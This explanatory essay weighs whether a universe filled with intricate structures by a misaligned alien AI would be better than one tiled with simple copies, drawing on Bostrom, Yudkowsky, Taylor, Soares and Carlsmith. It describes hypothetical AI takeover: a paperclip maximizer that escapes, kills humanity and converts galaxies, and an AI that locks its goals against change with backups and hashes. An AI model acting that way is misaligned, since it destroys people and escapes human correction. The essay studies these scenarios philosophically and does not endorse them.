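# Whether an intricate universe built by alien AI is better than a simple one

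## What is being compared, and what "better" could mean

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often considers a machine that becomes far more capable than people and pursues a goal that people do not share. In the extreme case, humanity dies out and the machine rearranges the matter in every star system it can reach to suit its goal. For anyone trying to prevent the disaster, all such outcomes are about equally bad, and much of the discussion stops there. Some philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether the outcomes differ in value, and in particular whether a universe full of intricate activity would be better than one full of copies of a single dull object, even if the activity meant nothing to any human.

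The comparison is between two imagined universes. In universe S (for simple), an AI has turned all the matter it can reach into copies of one simple pattern, which makes S a "tiled" universe. In universe C (for complex), a different AI has filled the same space with intricate structures that keep changing. These structures serve alien drives, meaning goals that the AI pursues for their own sake and that match nothing humans care about. Humans are gone from both universes, and neither contains suffering unless a particular case adds it. Suffering could otherwise settle the comparison regardless of complexity, since almost anyone would judge a universe of elaborate torture worse than a universe of paperclips.

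Someone can think C is better than S and still think both are catastrophes. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, an online discussion of whether a universe run by a paperclip-making AI is better than an empty one, a participant hesitates to say yes for fear that someone will then "prove" that enough paperclip makers outweigh a few humans. That conclusion follows only if small amounts of value add up without limit. The participant suggests a way to reject this premise, by letting some values count only when the more important ones are equal. A preference for C over S could be a tie-breaker of this kind.

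### Goals, and the machines that pursue them

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else. The older term for final value is "intrinsic value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) treats "in itself" and "for its own sake" as the same idea. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* distinguishes intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which is the value a thing has as an end. This distinction matters for S because all the objects in S have the same internal properties. If nothing else can affect their final value, the billionth copy is worth as much as the first. If relations to other things can also matter, such as being the only one of its kind, later copies could be worth less, and the repetition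 would count against S.

People also disagree about whether variety is valuable in itself or only for its effects. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on population ethics, argues that variety among good lives is valuable in itself. It also considers the rival view that variety matters only because it supports exploration and learning, and so makes lives go better. On that view, the variety in C has value only if it benefits someone.

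The AIs in these thought experiments are usually expected utility maximizers. Such an agent gives every possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, and picks the action *a* with the highest average utility, weighted by probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines utility as proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts. A thousand paperclips that last a year count for as much as one that lasts a thousand years. Paperclips are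 an arbitrary choice, and stand for any goal that looks pointless even to someone with cosmopolitan values, who would welcome very strange minds and ways of life.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we should not rely on a sufficiently intelligent AI to notice that paperclips are pointless. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty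 is needed to grasp them.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a reason not to favour C just because its builder may be brilliant. A paperclip maximizer that takes a person apart for atoms is not disagreeing with anyone about the worth of human life. It calculates only how many paperclips will result, so its behaviour is no evidence about what is good. Likewise, the AI's choice of C's structures over others reveals its drives, but not whether those structures are worth having.

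### Good for someone, or just good

A universe might be better because it is better *for* somebody in it. Philosophers call this kind of value welfare or well-being, and they usually sort theories of it into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, a paper critical of this scheme, traces it to Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that whoever lives it gets what they want. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them.

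S and C compare quite differently under the three theories. To a hedonist, C's intricacy doesn't matter unless something in C feels pleasure. Jeremy Bentham's hedonism, the simplest kind, measures pleasure only by its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that, on this view, a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than a flourishing human if the oyster lived long enough. Many people wouldn't trade the human life for the oyster's. John Stuart Mill tried to accommodate them by adding a third measure, the quality of a pleasure, but critics have long objected that this tacitly introduces a value other than pleasantness.

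On desire theories, if an AI can have desires in the sense that matters, the one that made S got what it wanted just as fully as the one that made C. C is then better only if it contains more beings with satisfied desires, or stronger desires. C does best on objective list theories, since an alien civilisation could have abundant knowledge and achievements, though some lists also include consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single theory of well-being applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AI, but some philosophers want one theory for humans and another for non-humans.

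C might also be good without being good for anybody. The same entry gives the example of a world that contains a single Vermeer painting and no viewers. If that world has any value, then well-being is not the only value. Welfarists hold that it is, so they have to deny that the world has any value, and they compare S with C only by who is in each universe and how they fare.

### Better by whose standards?

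"C is better than S" can mean that C ranks higher by a particular judge's standards. The speaker then has to name the judge, because a paperclip maximizer ranks a universe of paperclips above any C without making a factual mistake. People usually have in mind a human who has thought the matter over. But the sentence can also mean that C is better no matter who judges, just as seven is prime no matter who counts. Moral realists believe there are such truths, and anti-realists deny it.

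The comments on Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, include a long argument between moral realists and anti-realists. Toby Ord, a philosopher, complained that forum members treated anti-realism as nearly certain, although in a survey of philosophers 56.3% accepted or leaned towards realism and only 27.7% towards anti-realism. Another participant found a much narrower gap, 42.5% to 38.2%, among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. That gap is too small to justify confidence in either position.

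A participant named Roko proposed that the only realism worth discussing was a strong version, in which almost all beings with enough computing power and science would agree about what state the universe ought to be in. Ord thought that claim was false, but also beside the point. It is a prediction about what minds would believe, and clever minds can refuse to believe true things. If he is right, C could be better than S regardless of who judges, even if the maker of S never accepts it.

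Neither reading settles the question immediately. People do not know their own standards well enough to derive the answer from them. Dai, for example, admits that he cannot picture what the universe would look like if he could shape it to his desires, and someone who values novelty may discover on reflection that they valued it only for the enjoyment it gives. Realists still have to find out whether intricacy is good regardless of who judges.

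Standards can also change. One participant in the thread imagined a hostile AI that plants a story on the web that "inspires" a reader to adopt values that suit the AI, and asked what has gone wrong if the reader's own way of revising values produced the change. The reply was that the AI may have lied or shown a biased sample of the possibilities, and that even if it did neither, it steered the reader to values that almost no other set of arguments would have led to. A beautiful enough description of C could shift a reader's standards in a similar way, on a small scale.

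### Complicated goals and complicated results

"Complexity of value" is a thesis about goals. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and "adventure and novelty". The thesis is that no short program captures everything on such a list. (The next section covers the fragility of value, the further claim that a future missing any one of certain elements would be worth almost nothing.) The thesis doesn't imply that complicated things are valuable, or that an agent with complicated goals will make a complicated world. Dai argues against the second inference.

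He asks the reader to imagine an alien with all the values of a typical human plus one more, a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, which is matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The alien ranks this desire orders of magnitude above everything else, but behaves much like anyone else while it is out of reach. If the alien hands its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up rather simple, although those values are as complex as any human's.

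Dai suspects that something similar may be true of people, because most human desires do not scale. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has ten goals. Nine of them can each be completely satisfied with one galaxy, while the tenth benefits from every further galaxy. Given a billion galaxies, the agent uses nine for the first nine goals and the other 999,999,991 for the tenth. What the universe looks like then depends almost entirely on the tenth goal. If that goal is exploration, which one commenter lists among the human values that do scale, the universe need not be dull.

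Dai acknowledges that the calculation assumes the values add up. If they multiply, so that satisfying the tenth counts for little where the other nine go unmet, the agent has to satisfy all ten everywhere. Another commenter rejects both assumptions, arguing that separate "values" only roughly describe a preference that doesn't divide neatly into parts.

A commenter named Tim countered that simple goals can have complicated results. Winning at Go is an easy goal to state, but it has led people to write enormously complicated programs. Even filling the universe with orgasmium would require travelling between galaxies, farming stars, developing molecular nanotechnology and perhaps conquering other civilisations.

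His opponents answered with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. If the possible outcomes are finite in number, a program can run through them all, score each one and print the best. So the complexity of the best outcome is at most

K(set of possible outcomes) + K(utility function) + a constant.

If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, a simple goal cannot force a complex result, however much engineering the result takes. Tim correctly replied that "find a root of sin(*x*)" is a short problem with many solutions that take a great deal of information to specify, so his opponent made the narrower claim that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. The bound doesn't limit how a universe looks or how much machinery is at work in it. It also leaves out the large amount of information already in a real galaxy, which an AI has to work around.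 The section on random noise covers whether Kolmogorov complexity is the right measure.

The comment in that thread most relevant to C came from someone who accepted Tim's point about starships. The commenter imagined a magic button that turned everything into orgasmium directly, with no starships, and thought most people would not feel that anything valuable was missing. On this view, the complexity that human morality values is that of conscious minds and their societies, not that of technology built by unconscious optimizers.

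### Four ways C could be better

The most direct claim for C is that complexity is good in itself. Someone who believes this can prefer C even if neither universe contains any minds. *The Last Paperclip*, a short story, tries to make the strongest case for a similar claim, that a superintelligent AI is "aligned by definition" if all anyone asks is that it be interesting.

A different claim is that C is better because it contains moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake. Intricacy is then at most a sign that such beings may exist. A simple universe with moral patients in it could be valuable for the same reason, and if the simple object in S were a happy mind, S might be better.

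C's value might also come from by-products. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun argues that a civilisation devoted to paperclips would need vast amounts of steel, missions between planets, new science, and perhaps play and art to keep its thinkers inventive. If it kept agents with different software in competition, they might form partnerships and communities. He cites evolution as a precedent, since its only "instruction" was to multiply, yet it led to music and friendship. The argument also applies to S, at least while S is being built.

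Finally, C might be worth little now and grow into something good. Arun describes how this could happen where no central authority enforces the original goal. A machine that puts slightly more of its resources into copying itself and slightly less into making paperclips leaves more descendants, until only a trace of paperclip-making remains. A central controller makes this drift harder, but rogue parts could survive, as some cancer cells do, wherever removing them would take more resources than tolerating them. In this case C's present value is instrumental and depends on where the drift leads, and selection for self-copying could just as well lead to something worthless.

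Whether C is better is a separate question from whether an AI would build it. Bostrom offers three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will do: its designers managed to give it a certain goal, it inherited motives from a human brain that someone copied, or almost any goal would give it reason to take the same intermediate steps. None of these grounds depends on whether the outcome would be valuable. Someone can agree with Arun that a paperclip maximizer would build laboratories across the galaxy and still think the laboratories worthless. Arbital reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful AI, and that goals of high cosmopolitan value may not be among them. If he is right, C may be less likely than it looks, but that doesn't affect whether it is better than S.

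## A universe of paperclips, and the science it takes to make them

The best-known argument that a tiled universe would be worthless comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s. In the blog post *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. The system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

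Yudkowsky illustrates this in the post with three imagined minds rather than proving it, because a proof would take him back through three quarters of what he had written on the blog. One mind shares nearly every human value but has no sense of boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another seeks the feelings that humans most enjoy, whether or not they correspond to anything outside itself. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. The third has every human value except that it places no value on experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to savour them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible, but he thinks a universe without a witness "might as well not be".

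He claims that human value has more than one element whose loss alone would ruin the future, though not that every element is like this. If a mind that lacks only one of our values can produce a worthless universe, then a paperclip maximizer, which has none of them, could produce a good one only by accident.

The examples rely on two assumptions. The first is that values multiply rather than add, since otherwise the mind without boredom would still score well on everything else. The second is that each mind has the universe to itself and pushes its incomplete list of values to the limit. A person who never got bored would be odd, but hardly anyone would call that person's life worthless. The examples are therefore better evidence about all-powerful optimizers than about alien minds in general, but they still apply to the paperclip case.

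### Whether wonder can arrive by accident

Yudkowsky expects someone to object that a galaxy of agents quite unlike us could take great interest in their own goals. He would welcome a galaxy of beings who enjoy pleasures he can't begin to feel and trade in goods he can't imagine, and he says the future will look like this if things go right. But he predicts that without human values, the future will very probably be dull, with nothing delightfully strange about it.

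His reason is a principle he calls "no free lunch", which holds that valuable things come into existence because a goal system that values them acts to create them. Paperclips don't appear by themselves for a paperclip maximizer, and a wonderful alien universe won't appear by itself once nothing is left that wants one. Someone can abandon an old design rule to build a better mousetrap, but only because they have a higher standard for judging which mousetraps are better. If they abandoned every rule at once, including that standard, they would end up with a heap of wood shavings.

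The post also suggests why people find universe C so easy to like. People who try to be cosmopolitan still have values, though less visible ones, that keep them from thinking of the awful alternatives. When they imagine an alien future, they picture strange worlds worth visiting, not an unconscious machine stacking paperclips. This is a fair warning about C, because readers may picture something like a coral reef when "intricate structures that keep changing" also describes a large tax office's filing system.

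As a general law, though, "no free lunch" is false. Evolution produced music and friendship without aiming at them, as Arun points out in his defence of paperclip-making. Yudkowsky agrees about the history, and calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous" because it turned means of reproducing into things that people want for their own sake. People enjoy sex, for example, even when they use contraception and the sex does nothing for their genes. A competent maximizer wouldn't make that mistake. If friendship among its parts raised the paperclip count, it would keep the friendship only as long as that was true. The principle therefore needs a narrower form: a planner that keeps reviewing its by-products for usefulness will discard the valuable ones when they stop being useful, though some might stay useful for a very long time.

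### When the search stops paying

How long research stays useful depends on the trade-off between exploration (looking for a better method) and exploitation (using the best one known so far). Humans seek some novelty for its own sake, as the section on the best experience repeated forever discusses. An agent that cares only about paperclips looks for a new method only while it expects the search to lead to more paperclips in the end than using its current method would. Yudkowsky thinks that the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers would explore efficiently for a while and then repeat their best method "over and over and over". He pictures a paperclip maximizer that does a lot of research early on, perhaps gathers matter for ages before making any paperclips, and thinks less and less as the improvements get smaller.

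An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. An AI has a billion years in which to make paperclips. It can stop production for 1,000 years to search for a better method. The first search raises its efficiency by 10%, the next by 5%, the one after that by 2.5%, and so on. If *g* is the gain from search number *n*, the search pays when

*g* × (1,000,000,000 − 1,000*n*) > 1,000

The left side is the extra output over the remaining time, and the right side is the output lost during the search. Both are measured in years of production at the rate before the search.

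| Search | Gain in efficiency | Extra output (years) | Lost output (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | about 100 million | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5% | about 50 million | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.02% | about 195,000 | 1,000 |
| 17 | 0.00015% | about 1,526 | 1,000 |
| 18 | 0.00008% | about 763 | 1,000 |

The AI searches for a better method 17 times, then stops searching 17,000 years into its billion years. By then its method is about 21% better than the one it started with, and it repeats that method for the remaining 99.998% of its time.

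The time available and the length of each search have surprisingly little effect on how many searches the AI makes. Giving it a thousand times as long adds ten searches, and cutting the length of each search to a billionth adds thirty. The number depends much more on how quickly the gains shrink, and here each gain is half the one before. If the gains shrank more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the AI would search about 91,000 times over 91 million years. If every search gave another 10%, the AI would keep searching until only about 10,000 years were left. That can't happen with paperclips, because repeated gains of 10% grow without limit and a given amount of matter makes only so many paperclips, so returns have to diminish eventually. How steeply they diminish is an empirical question, and the answer could determine whether the AI does science briefly or for a very long time.

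### Perfect play and permanent rivals

*The Last Paperclip*'s author rejected Yudkowsky's picture of exploration in a discussion on LessWrong, arguing that boredom approximates the best possible solution to the exploration problem. Coast guards and fruit flies both search with Lévy flights, which consist of many short moves and an occasional long one, because this pattern is mathematically optimal. A superintelligence would have a better approximation and therefore "better boredom". But a good search pattern doesn't determine how long to search, and a coast guard crew using one still stops when it finds the boat.

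The author also argued from undecidable problems, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. If any of these affect how to fill the universe with paperclips, an ideal maximizer will never run out of interesting mathematics. Another participant replied that a problem isn't worth solving just because it exists, and that there are many ways to avoid or ignore the hard cases.

The same participant thought that perfect play in games is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence will be interesting. Poor players have few coherent strategies, middling players have many, and players close to perfection converge on a few again. Databases of provably perfect chess endgames are full of baffling moves whose only justification is that an exhaustive search found them. The video game *Elden Ring* is meant to challenge even a master for hours, but a player can finish it in under seven minutes,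 largely by running through a few doors and twitching in place to exploit a bug. Working out such a trick is interesting once, and after that every run is the same. The story's author conceded that a paperclip maximizer would be far less interesting if physics allowed a similar trick, such as a chain reaction that turned space directly into paperclips.

All this assumes that the problem stays the same, but rivals could change it. In *The Last Paperclip*, a man leaves the safety setting out of a line of code, and an AI escapes with the order to make paperclips. It can never completely defeat the AI that governs humanity, because it would have to destroy every enemy probe. Space therefore stays dangerous, and even the paperclip maker's simplest units can't be much less intelligent than humans. Its parts disagree about the best probe design, and occasionally the disagreement becomes something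 like a religious war.

The author admitted cheating by giving the humans' AI a head start, which lets it flee forever at nearly the speed of light. The author thought the real answer would depend on how common other intelligent life is. The critic expected any stalemate to break almost immediately, leaving trillions of years of plain paperclip-making. Competition doesn't reliably favour intelligence either. In *Tierra*, a simulated world of self-copying programs, and in similar contests, the winner is typically a very simple program that copies itself or attacks faster than its opponents can react.

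*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the different ways AI could end badly, gives a reason to expect AI to get bored even without rivals. A model that predicts each word from the ones before it easily gets stuck in a loop, because each repetition makes another more likely. Agents built on such models will almost certainly need a mechanism for breaking loops, and the essay suggests that boredom is much the same thing, spread over several timescales. Its guess is a 90% chance that AI successors would get bored in a way we could value. This is a reason to doubt that real AI would resemble a pure maximizer, but it is a weaker defence of the maximizer's universe, because an agent might need to break loops in its thinking and still run one production line for a trillion years. The essay accepts that a powerful predictor and planner could serve a stupid goal.

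### Interesting to whom?

In 2022, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor made a different objection on LessWrong. She accepted that the AI would want the science only as a means, but argued that the science could still be worth a great deal. Whatever an AI wants, it has reason to solve mathematical problems, develop advanced technology and study its own history, which includes ours. It also has reason to play games that resemble situations it might face, such as meeting aliens or finding that part of itself has drifted from its original goal. Humans find these activities interesting partly because they are useful for so many human goals. Taylor predicted that someone could write a great many books about a paperclip maximizer's lifetime, far more interesting than all the books written so far. She didn't think its universe would be worth nearly as much as one run by an AI that shared our values,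 but she thought it "somewhat likely" to be worth more than everything humanity has achieved to date.

The worked example doesn't refute Taylor. If the AI controls every star it can reach, 17,000 years of its undivided effort would far exceed all of human science, even though that is a tiny part of its billion years. Yudkowsky and Taylor could both be right, because his argument about exploration is about the share of time spent on discovery and hers is about the total.

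Taylor also challenged the imagined minds in *Value is Fragile*. She doubted that boredom is a human accident, because new information is useful to any agent that may face unknown situations. She also doubted that thoughts refer to real things by accident, because an accurate map of the world helps with any goal. These replies are weaker than they seem, because a mind that wants only the feeling of discovery can keep feeding itself false discoveries while holding the accurate beliefs it needs about its power supply.

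Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't sure anybody would be there to see the paperclip maximizer's achievements, and that definitely nobody would be there to be happy about them or appreciate them. He didn't consider that "particularly worthwhile". He had made a similar point in 2010, in a comment on *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism*, when a user posing as a paperclip maximizer talked about its feelings. He told the user that such a machine just outputs actions and has no "little ghost inside" that does the maximizing.

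Taylor replied that something would be there. The AI would still compress data from its senses into a picture of the world that included itself, which is part of what sight does for us. It would still track its progress with signals that it combined with other signals, which is part of what happiness does for us. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a mind, so for them these might be kinds of sight and happiness. She allowed that other designs might do the same job without any direct counterpart to happiness. She thought people differ in how far from their own kind of mind they will find value, from those who value only their own kind to those who value any mind that works. She didn't know how to settle this.

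Yudkowsky denied that it was a disagreement about values. He argued that anyone who imagines that "tracking progress using signals" feels like happiness from the inside is making a factual mistake, and would stop if they knew what he knows about minds. In his view, people who don't understand experience guess at simple definitions of it, and the things that fit those definitions tend to be useful for almost any goal, which makes it look as if any capable AI would have experiences. Other participants complained that he was relying on a theory of consciousness he had never written up. One defended him, saying that his point about simple definitions doesn't need the theory. For example, humans might have experiences because of some peculiarity in how they evolved to understand one another, and then an AI could easily lack them.

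Even if Yudkowsky is right about the AI's mind, his conclusion also requires the premise that achievement is worthless when nobody enjoys it. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake can accept everything he says about consciousness, reject that premise, and conclude that the maximizer's mathematics has some value.

### Better or worse than an empty universe

In the LessWrong thread *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, DataPacRat asked readers to choose between two outcomes. Under option A, all life and intelligence in the solar system, and presumably the universe, dies except for an intelligent paperclip-making AI. Under option B, the AI dies too. Anyone who chose A then had to compare the AI with a single bacterium, a population of trilobites and a population of australopithecines, until they found something of equal value. One participant chose A and placed the AI's value between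 that of the trilobites and the australopithecines, closer to the australopithecines. This participant valued the AI mainly as a memorial, since paperclips are a human invention.

The most systematic case for A came from a participant who suggested giving some weight to several moral theories. A paperclip maximizer has desires that paperclips can satisfy, which is good according to desire theories. It also senses, learns and grows, which may be good according to objective list theories. Its scientific, technical and philosophical achievements could have value under perfectionism, the view that excellence is good in itself. Under hedonism, its existence might be good or bad, depending on whether the best mind for making paperclips feels pleasure or pain. The participant concluded that, leaving aside what the AI does to other life, its existence is better than nothing but far worse than the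 best use of the same resources.

Another participant asked why hedonism should be the only theory on which the AI could have either positive or negative value. An AI that has turned the whole accessible universe into paperclips might also want to convert other parts of the multiverse but be unable to. If unsatisfied desires have negative value, the AI could be worse than nothing. The problem is greater for a maximizer whose utility rises with the number of paperclips, because it would want more however many it had. A desire theorist who wants to credit the AI has to say how to measure frustration, because that determines whether its desires count as mostly satisfied or mostly frustrated.

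Someone else compared the AI to a cow that wants to be eaten, and judged its life not worth living even if it enjoyed itself. A critic thought this was like refusing to buy friends strawberry ice cream because you prefer chocolate. The critic also asked whether having a single final goal rules out a rich structure of instrumental goals. Logically, it doesn't, since a chess player may want only to win and still spend a lifetime absorbed in openings.

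Several participants cared less about the AI's life than about the lives it would prevent. For one of them, the better option depended on whether and how life could arise again. If it could arise again naturally, option B was better, because the AI would probably stop it. If it could never arise naturally, option A was better, because an error in the AI might one day lead to something worthwhile. If life couldn't return by any route, option B was better, because the AI would spoil the cool things in the universe by turning them into paperclips. Another participant thought that losing later life might not matter much, because it might never arise or might destroy itself, and its values might be little better than the AI's if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believes.

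One participant also challenged the hope that the AI might slip up, pointing out that properly stored digital data doesn't mutate as genes do. With backups and cryptographic hashes (short codes used to check whether a file has changed), an AI could preserve its exact goals until the end of time with very few resources. Only bad decisions could then change them, and a superintelligence would work hard to avoid those. Someone replied that the AI might never have researched cryptography because making paperclips looked more urgent. But another commenter noted that advanced computers need error correction to work at all, so any AI capable of filling the universe would probably have it. These arguments weaken the idea that a paperclip universe could drift into something better, at least where one controller remains in charge.

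### If the work counts, harder paperclips are better

If the research does have value for its own sake, how much of it the universe contains depends on how hard paperclips are to make. Arun's AI makes them of steel, on a scale that takes missions to other planets. *Varieties of Doom* quotes Yudkowsky describing tiny molecular structures shaped roughly like paperclips. Making those might take much less engineering, and a shortcut like the one the story's author feared would take even less. Someone who values the engineering has to prefer the universe where paperclips are harder to make. Some perfectionists could accept this, since more difficult achievements often seem greater. Others may decide that they valued science for the understanding, or for somebody's pleasure in it, and that extra difficulty in bending wire adds neither.

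Building the simple universe, S, takes research too, so the advantage of the intricate universe, C, is that its complexity can last longer. C's intricate structures serve the AI's drives directly, so they needn't end when further discovery stops being useful. In S, the AI stops doing research once its best method is good enough, and then just repeats that method. Any conscious researchers would disappear too, because the AI would have kept them only while they helped it make more paperclips.

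## A universe shared out among many alien goals

The makers of the intricate universe, C, have many different goals. One AI might have hundreds of unrelated drives, or several AIs might divide the stars among themselves, each with its own goal. Either arrangement would probably produce more varied results than one AI with one goal. Commenters on *Value is Fragile* argued about whether the results would be any better.

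A commenter named Jordan imagined a distant future in which paperclip maximizers from different galaxies each have a slightly different idea of what a paperclip is, and thought it might be "quite interesting". Jordan didn't think this made it worth having, and added "Screw the paperclips", even if they turned out to be more elegant and interesting than us. Another commenter liked the idea and compared it to a cyclic cellular automaton, a grid of coloured squares in which each square takes the next colour in a fixed cycle whenever a neighbour already has that colour. From a random start, the grid fills with rotating spirals. These are fun to watch for a while, but it is hard to see what value a galaxy-sized version would have.

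### Rivals that keep each other curious

A more serious argument for rivalry came from a commenter who thought Yudkowsky's claims about boredom apply fully only if one AI quickly outgrows all its competitors. The commenter sorted animals by whether they seem to mind boredom. Spiders, sea urchins, most fish and perhaps alligators live very monotonously, while parrots, dogs, cats and humans suffer without stimulation. The first group mostly have small brains, short lives, many offspring and a narrow habitat, so their species can adapt by natural selection. The second group live longer, in changing surroundings, and have to adapt by learning.

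AIs that kept competing would keep changing each other's surroundings, so only those that never stopped learning would stay powerful. The commenter thought these AIs would need something like boredom. The commenter therefore wanted researchers to study the conditions that produced curiosity, consciousness and affection, and to keep the future within those conditions, instead of trying to write human values into a machine.

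The evidence for this is thin. The commenter admitted that no minds on Earth evolved independently of the others, and judged which animals don't mind boredom mainly by how little they move. The commenter included molluscs among these animals, but octopuses are molluscs with short lives and many eggs, and aquarium keepers give them puzzles to keep them occupied. Another participant guessed that an evolved alien species had a medium chance of wanting a steady trickle of novelty as humans do, and that a paperclip maximizer had a low one. An AI that learned only in order to keep up with its rivals could stop, like the paperclip maximizer, once learning was no longer useful.

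Competition is even less likely to produce affection. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, thinks humans came to care about so many others because of an unusual mix of circumstances. People's success depended on more than their relatives, they were too stupid to calculate what each kindness would gain them, and natural selection didn't have time to remove the excess kindness. Superintelligent rivals could do the calculation. Soares also considered raising an AI in a pen with many others and rewarding it for multiplying. He expected this to bring us almost no closer to a future as good as the one an average alien species would create, because AIs and animals are built so differently and the designers would get the pen wrong in many ways.

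The rivalry might not last either. Yudkowsky thinks that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, and Soares expects advanced civilisations to trade because war would waste resources that both sides want. If they are right, selection stops once the parties reach an agreement, and the universe then serves whatever drives they happened to have at the time.

### The ant queen and the puppet shows

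Like Yudkowsky, Soares would welcome a universe of strange minds having fun in ways he struggles to understand. But in a 2023 essay he denied that an AI would automatically share this wish. In one of the essay's parables, humans meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones would gladly murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but they are too weak, so they offer to trade instead. When the humans ask whether conscious beings don't naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is "a you thing", meaning that such respect is a human trait and not one all conscious beings share.

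A second parable describes a universe much like C. An engineer expects an AI to have complicated values and is glad, because he values complexity and the achievement of complex goals. The AI then kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform exaggerated dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. No two of the puppets' utterances are alike, and many depend chaotically on their surroundings, so the shows are complex in the technical sense. Nobody watches them, and the AI has no feelings about them. Soares sarcastically asks whether this is a happy tale.

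The parable is a good counterexample to the idea that many drives and endless variety are enough to make a universe good. It is less helpful for finding out what is missing, because several things are wrong at once. The puppets feel nothing, they have no audience, their dances seem to mean nothing, and the AI burned children for fuel to get started. A reader could object to any of these without minding the variety.

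Another engineer in the parable asks who counts as monotonous. To an AI that wants only tiny molecular squiggles, people who turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations look just as single-minded, since they never use a galaxy for squiggles. How varied a universe seems depends partly on which differences the observer cares about, so a universe shaped by a hundred alien drives could look drab and uniform to humans.

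In 2022, Soares sorted possible futures into seven grades, from strong utopia to strong dystopia, and gave estimates of their odds that he called rough and unstable. He guessed that if humanity never builds superintelligence, humans have a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe, evolved aliens have a 50% chance of taking it, and a hostile AI built by aliens has a 30% chance. Overall, his odds for this scenario work out at about 3% for strong utopia, 15% for weak utopia, 21% for "pretty good", 15% for conscious "meh", 42% for unconscious "meh", 3% for weak dystopia and almost nothing for strong dystopia.

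He ranked four futures and thought each was worth less than the one before by a large factor: a universe that follows humanity's considered wishes, one run by humans without superintelligence, one that follows a random alien species' considered wishes, and one run by a random misaligned AI. He still expected the aliens' universe to be much better than an empty one. Evolved aliens are more likely to have something in common with us, whereas he expected that the AIs humans are on course to build would make something simple and boring.

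Soares found it plausible that people would, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures to an empty one, even if none of the creatures were conscious. They might still have an amazing history, a weird culture and complex minds. This is hard to reconcile with his contempt for the puppet shows, which are also complex and unconscious, unless the value depends on how the complexity arose or what it is for. The creatures pursue their own goals rather than acting out someone else's, as the puppets do.

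### How close a goal has to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, examines the argument that an AI with a goal close to ours would produce almost nothing we value. In familiar situations, outcomes that score well by a slightly wrong goal also tend to score well by ours. But a very powerful AI searches a much larger space of possibilities, where the two scores may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, we should expect the best outcome by the AI's goal to be about as valuable to us as a random arrangement of matter. AI researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

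Carlsmith borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander. Utilitarians and religious moralists both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But if each group took its principles to the extreme, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the religious moralists might spend all their time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise.

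He doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. It also applies too broadly, since nothing limits it to machines, and two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might count as paperclip maximizers to each other. Paperclips are also a poor example of a near miss, because they have hardly anything to do with human values. A fairer example would be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. He finds it much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its actions differed radically from those of an AI with the right ideas.

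Katja Grace makes a related objection in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. The standard examples of fragility leave a value out entirely, which is different from getting it slightly wrong. She guesses that values an AI acquires through machine learning, even if somewhat off, would preserve much more of what matters than values a person tries to write down.

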